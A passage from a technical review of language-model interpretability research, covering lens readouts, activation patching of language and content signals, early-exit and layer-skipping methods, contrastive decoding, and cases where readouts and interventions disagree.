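A single example can show that this kind of change is possible and that at least one Chinese answer depends on a direction that the lens labels with an English word, but not how often the swap works. The same technique often failed on the two-step questions. Repeating the swap on many Chinese prompts, with the directions for 大 and 长 as a comparison, would give a success rate for each language's directions. The Chinese directions should come from a lens fitted on Chinese text, because the fitting language can determine which word the lens shows.

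English words with two meanings would allow a sharper test of whether the model translates literally through English. The French "léger" (not heavy) and "lumière" (what a lamp gives off) both translate as "light", but Chinese uses 轻 for the first and 光 for the second. If the middle layers held only the English word, patching them from the "lumière" prompt into the "léger" prompt shouldn't change the Chinese answer. If they held concepts, the patch should change the answer from 轻 to 光. The test would need to exclude layers where the model can still attend to the French word.

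### A switch to English before the content arrives

*Language Defaults Before Content*, by Qian and Scherrer, is the most detailed study of when language and content take effect. They looked for sentences that a model translated well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, but poorly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, with the same meaning in both cases. They then copied the vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, at a single layer, and let the model write its translation. The patch applied only while the model produced the first token.

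A copied vector could improve the translation because it contains the sentence's meaning or because it contains something that all successful prompts share. To tell these explanations apart, Qian and Scherrer used four kinds of donor vector. The matched donor came from the same sentence, and the shuffled donor from a different one. The mean donor was the average over all successful prompts, rescaled to a normal length. For the mean-difference donor, they subtracted the average over unsuccessful prompts from the average over successful ones and added the result to the model's own vector instead of replacing it.

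The main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. For six pairs of directions in which the successful prompt asked for English, the researchers used chrF++ to score the output against an English reference translation. This metric measures overlap in words and letter sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Donor | Gain when patching layer 15 | Gain when patching layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
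| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching gained less than 2 points with any donor. At layer 16, all four donors worked, and the matched donor did no better than one from an unrelated sentence. The patch therefore supplied an instruction to write English, not the meaning of the sentence. Depending on the pair, 68 to 94 percent of outputs were in English. Adding one fixed direction had nearly the same effect as copying a whole vector.

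The content took effect one layer later. When a pair shared a target language, the language could not switch, so only the content could help. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. At layer 16, the gap between them was only 0.43 points.

The contrast was sharper on reading-comprehension questions. The researchers took questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With matched donors, accuracy rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with shuffled and mean donors stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The patched run gave the same answer as the donor run in 80 percent of cases, so the information that appears at layer 17 in this task may be only the letter of the answer.

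The one-layer gap is good evidence that content reaches the last token after the English signal does. It doesn't show that the model understands the sentence after choosing English, because the sentence's meaning must already be present at the positions of its words. The English signal at layer 16 can't be an English translation of the answer, because a vector from an unrelated sentence supplies it equally well. This makes one version of literal translation unlikely.

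When the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch happened less often and mostly at layers 22 to 24. It occurred in 44 percent of outputs when Chinese replaced Khmer, 12 percent when Swedish replaced Norwegian Nynorsk, and 8 percent when Russian replaced Ukrainian. By these layers, the copied vector may already determine the first word of the translation. The model could then continue in Swedish because the text begins with a Swedish word, rather than because the vector contains a separate choice of language.

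### Replication and sparse features

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two other models, each with 32 layers.

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same in all three. The stages are less distinct in Llama than in Gemma, because Llama's switch built up gradually over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor was already slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13. The layers in the last column are the least certain part of the result because, at least in Gemma, they are based on the pairs with the fewest successful switches.

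The researchers also looked for the English signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of active features. In Gemma, vector donors put 76 to 97 percent of outputs into English at the layer where the switch began. Adding or removing the language features they had found left the figure between 0 and 5 percent. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by contrast, edited late language features successfully. The two studies found features with different methods and at different depths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A language signal may be spread over many features in the middle of a model and concentrated in a few near the end.

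### English as a default or as an early target

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 an English default. A default usually means what the model would produce without a more specific instruction, so it should also be present when the prompt asks for Russian. But the donors that switched the output to English all came from prompts that asked for English. The patching therefore shows that a request for English takes effect early, but it doesn't show that English is the default.

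The success of the mean-difference donor makes this problem clearer. That donor is the average vector for prompts asking for English minus the average for prompts asking for another language. If both kinds of prompt had the same English signal at layer 16, the subtraction would cancel it, and adding the difference couldn't switch the output to English. It did, so the two kinds of prompt must already differ at that layer in a way that affects the output language.

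The model could still default to English in a weaker sense. All prompts might start with a tendency towards English, while those asking for Russian also have a marker that causes later layers to switch to Russian. Adding the mean difference would then remove the marker and leave the tendency towards English. The experiment can't distinguish this from a model that processes requests for English sooner. It might also be easier to push a model into English than into other languages, particularly as the researchers selected prompts on which the original translation was poor.

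The early signal also occurs for languages other than English. The early group of switches includes a pair whose donor had German as its target language, and Qian and Scherrer describe the default as covering English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. This may explain why Dumas and colleagues could switch Llama-2 from Chinese to Italian as early as layer 12. Repeating their experiment in the other direction, with Chinese as the donor's target language, would show whether the early signal they found also depends on the language.

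The best evidence for a default to English in prompts that don't ask for it comes from the logit lens. One sign is the rise and fall of English function words in translation from English to Nynorsk, described earlier. In translation into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The late part of this timing matches the patching results well.

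The early part matches less closely. At layer 16, where patching already switched the output, English function words were still almost absent from the readout, and they didn't peak until layer 22. The source text was also in English, and many English sentences begin with a function word such as "the", so part of the rise could come from the source sentence. Translating from Chinese into Nynorsk would rule this out, but the usual objections to reading English from the unembedding would still apply.

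Schut and colleagues have a result that comes closer to testing a default. They mixed the vectors for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1 - \alpha) h_{\text{English}}$$

The models usually still gave the right city, with an accuracy between those for the two languages, which suggests that they represent the fact similarly in both. They also tended to answer in English. For mixtures of German and English, Llama-3.1-70B was most likely to do so. If English is the default, we would expect models to prefer it when the vector contains conflicting instructions, but they could also prefer it because the English part of the mixture has a stronger effect on the output.

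A donor prompt that does not request any language would avoid both problems. Dumas and colleagues built suitable prompts for another purpose, with examples that pair random words in random languages and so do not imply a target language. Copying vectors from these prompts into a prompt that asks for Russian, at the layers where Qian and Scherrer found the switch, would directly test whether the model defaults to English. If the model then wrote English, a request for English could not be the cause. If it still wrote Russian, the result would be harder to interpret, because later layers could recover the instruction from the prompt.

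## Stopping early and skipping layers

Early exit outputs a middle layer's prediction instead of the final one, so it tests only whether the two match. A match supports the claim that models settle on answers early, but it doesn't show that the readout describes what the model is computing. Early exit also can't determine what the vector contains at a stage where the readout is in English, because a model stopped there would write "flower" whether the vector held the English word or a concept close to it.

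How well a middle layer predicts the output also depends on the decoder. The logit lens can fail because the layer uses different coordinates from the final layer, while success with a tuned lens, or in a model trained to exit early, can come from the added training.

### An exit rule step by step

After a given layer, an exit rule decodes the vector and calculates a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers for that position. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM; Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) tested three confidence scores: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the cosine similarity between the vectors of consecutive layers, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the top token already matches the final one.

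Suppose an eight-layer model is given the text "Schubert was born in" and computes the gap between its top two next-token probabilities after layers 2, 4 and 6. The table shows the top token after each of these layers, with the gap in brackets.

| Full model's token | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | the (0.20) | Germany (0.65) | Vienna (0.70) |
| in | in (0.50) | in (0.80) | in (0.95) |
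| 1797 | the (0.30) | 1810 (0.40) | 1797 (0.60) |
| . | . (0.70) | . (0.90) | . (0.95) |

With a threshold of 0.9, "in" exits after layer 6 and the full stop after layer 4, while the other two tokens use all eight layers. The model runs 26 layers instead of 32, which saves 19 percent, and all four tokens match the full model's. With a threshold of 0.6, it runs only 16 layers but writes "Germany" instead of "Vienna". An oracle rule, which exits as soon as the top token matches the final one, would also need 16 layers but would make no mistakes. It has to run the full model first, so it saves no time, but it is useful for measuring how much early agreement exists.

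The example scores each token as if the earlier ones were correct. In real generation, the model would continue from "Germany", and the rest of the sentence might change. Schuster and colleagues found that changes near the start of an output harm it more than later ones, so they used a threshold that starts strict and relaxes as the text goes on.

Exiting early also leaves gaps in the data that later tokens need. Attention at layer 7 uses a key and a value for every earlier token, calculated from that token's vector after layer 6. A token that exited after layer 4 has no such vector. Schuster and colleagues copied its last available vector to all the skipped layers, and each layer then calculated its own keys and values from the copy. When an oracle chose the exits, the model's news summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the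 full model. Copying the finished keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02.

### Models trained to exit early

The oracle in that experiment needed an average of 1.53 of the model's eight layers per token. Without an oracle, the rule based on the probability gap used 5.73 layers under a strict limit on how much the summaries could differ from the full model's, for an estimated speedup of 1.4 times. Under a looser limit, it used 2.62 layers, for an estimated speedup of 2.6 times. The rule based on cosine similarity between layers saved almost nothing on the same summaries.

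These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary language models. Schuster and colleagues trained their model, a version of Google's T5, to predict the next token from every layer, and weighted each layer's loss in proportion to the layer's number. The first layer received about 3 percent of the total weight and the last 22 percent. T5 also has a separate encoder, which processes the whole article before the eight decoder layers generate any text. So a model trained this way can predict most tokens at early layers once an encoder has processed the input, but other models may not.

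In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied similar training to decoder-only models, the usual design today. They first looked at the ordinary Llama 1 7B as it wrote a short Python function. On average, a token needed 23.45 of 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. A token's predictability was a poor guide to how many layers it needed. The word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers, while "range" appeared at layer 7, disappeared between layers 22 and 26, and then came back.

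Several Llama models were trained further with layers skipped at random, later ones more often. An added loss rewarded correct predictions from earlier layers through the model's single unembedding. The table compares the results of stopping at layer 16 of 32.

| Model and test | Full original model | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, after LayerSkip training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
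| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia perplexity | 5.63 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 46.0% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA (open answers) | 58.5% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5% | 0% | 14.8% |

Guessing uniformly over Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the original model's layer 16 is close to useless when decoded directly. The vectors there may still contain plenty of information in other coordinates. We can't tell how much from the last column, because LayerSkip's training changed the model itself.

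Llama 2 keeps most of its MMLU score when stopped at layer 16 but almost none of its TriviaQA score. Elhoushi and colleagues note that a multiple-choice question requires one token from a few options, while an open answer requires several correct tokens from the whole vocabulary. Readout studies that score only the letters A to D therefore make early decisions look more common than they are in free text.

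LayerSkip can also recover from wrong early exits. The early layers draft several tokens, the remaining layers check them together, and the model discards everything after the first disagreement. This "self-speculative decoding" ran 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary generation. Even unreliable early predictions save time if they are right often enough to offset the time spent checking them.

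### Current models without retraining

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether newer models can exit early without modification. Their oracle let a token exit once the cosine similarity between a layer's logits and the final logits passed a threshold. For each model and task, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than 5 points.

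| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Accuracy, full → early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 41 → 38 | 2.13% | 21 → 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 54 → 52 | 0.04% | 37 → 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 76 → 73 | 0.18% | 85 → 82 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 24 → 24 | 0% | 53 → 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 41 → 39 | 0.62% | 54 → 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 74 → 69 | 4.48% | 61 → 57 |

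These savings are tiny, and a real exit rule would do worse. But the oracle is stricter than one that checks only the top token. It makes the model continue if the other 100,000 or so scores differ from their final values, even when the layer already ranks the right token first. The results come from 100 questions per task and use the plain unembedding. They show that these models can't simply stop early, but they don't show that the middle layers lack the answer.

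Wei and colleagues describe a decline across model generations. The drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3 fits that pattern, but GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, allowed the most skipping. The evidence for the decline also rests partly on a score that combines similarity with the share of layers skipped and averages over all layers. If the score weights both equally and maps a cosine of 0 to a similarity of 0.5, a model whose middle-layer logits were unrelated to its output would score about 0.47. Llama 3 8B scores 0.46 and Llama 2 7B scores 0.52, so small differences in this score mean little.

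There is better evidence that training itself makes middle layers harder to decode. Across Pythia 12B's published training checkpoints, the middle layers became less similar to the output. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B also matched its final logits at a later layer than the base model did. Larger models generally had higher scores.

Methods that report bigger savings usually add a trained part or keep the late layers. *River-LLM* (2026) estimates a speedup of up to 3.3 times for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, with a 6 percent drop in accuracy. The estimate uses a pre-trained exit layer and assumes that filling in the missing keys and values takes no time. *TIDE* (2026) trains a small router to choose each token's exit. In one mode, though, the model still runs every layer to keep the stored keys and values intact, so the exit only determines which vector the model decodes.

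*KnapSpec* (2026) explains that self-speculative methods can work without training. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) lists speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times on Llama 3 for the training-free method CLaSp, and 1.3 to 1.6 times for another, SWIFT. Both draft by skipping selected layers instead of stopping early. Their success shows that many tokens don't need every layer, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has finished its prediction halfway through.

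### DoLa and the contrast between layers

If late layers add facts to an early guess, comparing the two readouts might bring out the facts. This is the idea behind *DoLa* by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023). At each token, the method picks the early layer $M$ whose readout differs most from the final one, within a set range of layers, and scores each token $t$ by

$$\log \frac{q_N(t)}{q_M(t)}$$

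where $q_N$ is the final probability and $q_M$ the early one. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, so that very unlikely words can't win through a large ratio.

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Washington State. The final layer gives "Seattle" 40 percent and the correct "Olympia" 30 percent, while the early layer gives them 40 and 5 percent. The ratios of final to early probability are 1 and 6, so "Olympia" gets 86 percent after the softmax. If the early layer gave both cities 0.1 percent, the ratios would be 400 and 300, and "Seattle" would stay ahead. DoLa can help only when the early readout favours the wrong answer more strongly than the final layer does.

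In LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues found that readouts for names and dates kept changing in the last layers, while those for function words and words copied from the question barely changed after the middle. Their decoding method, DoLa, raised that model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 40.6 to 63.8 percent on one measure, the share of probability on true answers. But they added up the log ratios over each answer's tokens without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour answers for their length. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) corrected this and tested ten models.

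| Model | TruthfulQA, without → with DoLa | FACTOR, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

About half of the original gain on Llama 1 survives the correction, and most other models gain nothing. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers start rising at the same layer. Before that layer the readout hardly distinguishes between them, as in the example with 0.1 percent for both cities. *PruneCD* (2025) found that early exit gave no useful contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing eight middle layers and running the later layers as usual gave a more informative contrast.

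However, DoLa's benefits extend beyond Llama 1 and Pythia. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B's score on the same TruthfulQA measure rose from 47.5 to 57.7 percent, although contrastive methods lowered Gemma-2-2B's FACTOR scores. The general account that factual answers gradually overtake plausible ones in the late layers doesn't hold across models.

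### Removing and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and tested the models on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, except when the change was at the very start or end. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than removing one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

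The later layers can be necessary as a group even if the model can do without any one of them. Suppose the correct token is 3 points behind a rival token halfway through a model, and each of ten later layers adds half a point to its score. It finishes 2 points ahead. With any one of these layers removed, it still finishes 1.5 points ahead, but if the model stops halfway, it is 3 points behind. Removing one layer tests whether the remaining layers are enough, whereas early exit removes all the later layers at once.

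Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine word pieces into words and names, and the next layers build features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction. From about the middle, many neurons promote particular next tokens, and in the last layers neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. They suggest that the promoting neurons' effects combine like votes, which would explain why removing one layer has so little effect.

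### Damage to the current token and to later ones

A layer can affect the token the model is about to write and, through attention, later tokens. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. For example, if a later layer normally adds (2, 0) but adds (2, 1) after the skip, the change is 50 percent. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so even a rarely used connection would show up.

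Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model strongly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed those updates much less, but affected the output for the current token about as much. They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked at the later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and rarely produces results that other tokens use.

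Work on faster prompt processing supports this. A model doesn't have to predict the next word at each prompt token, so it needs the late layers there only for their keys and values. According to *RidgeFill* (2026), a method called SwiftKV calculates these from an earlier layer's output, after training on about 680 million tokens to restore quality. SwiftKV and a similar method lose quality once they skip more than half the layers. These results agree only roughly with those of Csordás and colleagues, because SwiftKV replaces the missing keys and values with good approximations.

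When a model exits late while generating a token, copying vectors into the skipped layers may therefore be fairly harmless. The greater risk is a wrong token, because every later prediction will take it as input.

### Easy and hard tasks

If models stopped working on easy predictions early, harder problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues measured this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

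$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A three-layer model with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have a depth score of 1.5. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also found that models didn't use more layers on harder tasks. The share of layers that did substantial work was about the same across Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and models trained to write long reasoning used no more of their depth than the base models.

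A fixed depth isn't inevitable, since small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps. Extra layers can also still help a model that uses a fixed depth. When two Qwen 2.5 models were compared, vectors from the smaller one best predicted those at the same relative depth in the larger one, as if the larger model spread a similar computation over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the part of the prediction error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it.

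Removing layers, by contrast, hurts some tasks much more than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing a single layer could sharply lower scores on GSM8K and on a coding test, while news summaries hardly got worse. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), models with one or two layers removed often got stuck in loops when writing long reasoning. One reached the right answer to a maths problem and then kept rechecking cases it had already ruled out.

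Length explains part of this difference. If removing a layer introduces a serious error at 1 percent of tokens, a one-token answer avoids such errors 99 percent of the time, but a 300-token solution avoids them only 5 percent of the time. Maths could therefore be fragile even if none of its tokens needed more layers than usual. But length isn't the whole explanation, because *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that multiple-choice maths questions were sensitive to removals across more of Llama-3.1-8B than common-sense questions were.

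The difference between easy and hard tokens is better supported, though its size is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues compared the tuned lens's top token at layer 10 with the model's final one. The two matched almost twice as often when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. They call this an early-exit experiment, but no model stopped early or continued from its own early predictions. Part of the difference could also come from the tuned lens's tendency to show frequent words in early layers. And an exit rule couldn't determine in advance which matches to trust.

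### Whether late layers only sharpen the prediction

Strictly speaking, sharpening makes a model more confident without changing the order of the tokens. For instance, doubling the scores 2, 1 and 0 raises the top token's probability from 67 to 87 percent. Late layers do more than sharpen. In Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the model's final top five starts to rise sharply only around the middle of the model, so the candidates are still changing in the second half. Some of that change could be a shift in coordinates, but the attention heads that push GPT-J towards false labels do change its answers. The last layers can also reduce confidence. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models the readout's probabilities became more spread out near the end.

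Late layers may carry out separate steps of a calculation, as they did in Claude Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of such steps in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, but the models and tasks differed. Solutions to GSM8K problems include most intermediate results, so predicting a single token seldom requires computing several that aren't written down.

Language models decide some tokens before the final layers, mainly function words, copied words and the later pieces of a name, and models trained to decide early often do so. The evidence is against current models deciding whole answers early, at least if deciding early means that the model could stop at that layer and write the same text. The middle layers may still determine more answers than the unembedding can decode. To find out how many, researchers could repeat the oracle test of Wei and colleagues with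 a tuned lens, letting each token exit as soon as the lens's top token matches the final one. However, because the lens is trained, it might perform some of the late layers' computation itself.

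## Cases where readouts and interventions disagree

In many of the experiments so far, readouts and interventions agree. For instance, the Jacobian lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer. But steering can change a model's answers when no lens shows the relevant content, and a lens can show a word that doesn't affect the answer.

### Steering without a readable answer

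*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or giving a word's first letter. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, Nadaf ran 15 questions with and without solved examples in the prompt and averaged the vectors at the last token for each condition. Nadaf then added the difference between the two averages, called the function vector, to new prompts without examples.

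On country capitals, the Llama base model got 8 percent right without steering and 88 percent right with the function vector added at layer 4, for the best wording of the prompt. Yet the right capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6 percent of cases at any layer. Among the 72 combinations of model and task, Nadaf counted ten where steering worked and the lens failed, and three where the opposite happened.

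The lens readings came from runs without steering, which makes the comparison less striking. The model rarely gave the capital in those runs, so the lens would not be expected to show it often. The steered runs are a better test. In Mistral's instruction-tuned version, steering raised the lens's score on object colours from 1 to 92 percent, but in Llama the score on capitals stayed below 8 percent at every layer.

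That is odd, because the last layer's readout is the model's output, and 88 percent of the steered outputs were correct. Most likely, the two scores measure different things. An output passed if the capital occurred anywhere in its first five tokens, while a lens readout passed only if it showed the capital's first token immediately. An answer that starts with a line break would therefore pass the output test and fail the lens test. The first-letter task has the same problem. Without steering, Llama's instruction-tuned version gave the right letter 27 percent of the time, although the letter was in the lens's top ten in under 5 percent of cases even at the last layer. The gap for capitals therefore doesn't show that the answer stayed hidden throughout the model.

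### A weak tuned lens and a weak probe

Nadaf also applied a form of the tuned lens to 14 unreadable combinations (the main comparison lists only ten). Thirteen remained unreadable, and the score for capitals in Llama stayed at 5.6 percent.

This lens was much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues designed. Its diagonal map could rescale each number in the vector and add a constant, but it couldn't move information from one number to another. For Llama, it had about 8,000 adjustable values per layer, compared with 16.8 million for a full affine map. Suppose a middle layer represents France as (0, 3) and Japan as (0, −3), and the unembedding uses only the first number. A diagonal map gives both countries the same first number, whereas a full map can copy the second number into the first. Failure to decode information is stronger evidence that it is absent when the decoder is more capable,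 although Nadaf argues that failure under the more limited map is the stronger negative result.

Small neural networks trained to name the answer recovered five of the ten combinations. At layer 2, they ranked the right token for Llama's capitals in their top ten 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a control trained on shuffled answers. Their failure on the other five is only weak evidence that the answers were absent, because they also missed answers that the logit lens found easily. In the Gemma base model, the lens found up to 93 percent of the capitals, while the networks found none. This is probably because Nadaf tested them on countries missing from the training set, so most of the right capitals had never appeared as answers in training.

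There may also be no reason to expect a function vector to decode to an answer. Suppose one number in the residual stream represents the country, and another is 1 when the task is to name its capital. A later layer writes the capital only when the second number is 1. Steering adds the same vector for every country to set that number to 1, so the vector can't contain "Paris" or "Tokyo". At most, we could expect it to decode to a word like "capital".

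Nadaf reaches a similar conclusion. Even function vectors that gave over 90 percent accuracy decoded mostly to fragments such as "deo" and "aday", which suggests that they contain an instruction for a computation rather than its result. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that one fixed direction could switch the output to English several layers before English function words peaked in the readout. Steering can therefore succeed at a layer where the model has not yet computed an answer, and a lens readout that shows no answer there is correct.

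### A language name the model can do without

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* produced the opposite mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages that never named the language they were written in, followed by different tasks. They then swapped the Jacobian lens direction for the language's name with the direction for another language's name.

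| Task | Answer for a Spanish passage | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence was inserted) | Yes | Yes |

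Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. When the model had to name the language or draw an inference from it, its answer changed to match the swap on essentially every trial. The swap hardly changed the model's continuations or its detection of foreign sentences.

The model must have some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't need the direction for the word "Spanish" at the tokens where the researchers made the swap. Those were the tokens of the question, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words in the passage. The experiment shows that the same decoded word can be essential for one task and irrelevant to another. The English words in Llama-2's middle layers might likewise be present without helping to produce the Chinese answer, and a swap that works on one prompt doesn't show that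 those words matter on other prompts.

### A count that appears only on request

The same study found information that the model uses but the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages broken into lines of similar length. The model had to continue the text, report how long a line was, or give the first letter of that number. Continuing the text at the right width requires some measure of line length, but numbers were almost entirely missing from the readouts when the model did this.

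In one example, the readout showed numbers at 20 positions when the model had to report the length, which it gave as 46. It showed them at even more positions when the model had to give the first letter of that number, F. Swapping the numbers 40 to 49 for 60 to 69 changed the answers to 65 and S but did not move the line breaks. The pattern held across 11 passages.

Verb tense was a similar case. The model continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the readouts, but the word did appear when the model was asked about the timing of the events. A readout can therefore fail to show a property the model is using, even though the same lens shows it for the same text under a different question.

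The failed swap is weak evidence about where the model stores the line length. The size of a swap depends on the difference between the vector's amounts along the two directions, which is 2.5 for amounts of 3 and 0.5 but only 0.1 for amounts of 0.1 and 0. If the vector has almost nothing along either direction, the swap barely changes it.

This probably explains some failures in a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words. Swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials and failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present. Number words were the most weakly present, and swapping them worked poorly. Either the model computes with small numbers in some other way, or the lens's directions for number words don't match the ones the model uses.

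### Successful edits through a dormant route

An intervention can also give exactly the predicted output by changing a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into the numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so it simply copies its input. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

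We can now copy the value of the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. This changes the numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$ and left $h_3$ unchanged, though the result appears to show where the network stores its input.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The test sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction in the feed-forward network of layer 8 so that patching it would transfer the order of the names. This patch cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, although patching the network's entire activation slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that the network's output weights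 ignore, the patch cut the preference by only 13.5 percent.

A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the residual stream did much better on the same check. Its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent, where a value above 100 means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Lens-based edits also act on the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

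Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They show that the check can also discredit the right direction. In the tiny network, applying it to $h_3$ leaves only 20 percent of the effect if the remaining direction keeps its reduced length. If the remaining direction is rescaled to length 1, both $h_3$ and the dormant direction keep their full effect, because only one direction in the network affects the output. Either way, the check can't identify the right direction in this example. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward network can write in hundreds of directions.

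Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The intervention with the 46.7 percent effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the measure shows a reduction of about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer this measure because several components with such effects could together change the answer. But a changed answer is much better evidence that a model uses a decoded word than a weakened preference is.

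### Directions with more effect than the whole vector

Copying only the part of a vector that lies along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole vector moves a score by 4 points and copying the part along one direction moves it by 12, the remaining parts together must move it by about −8. The larger effect doesn't mean the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

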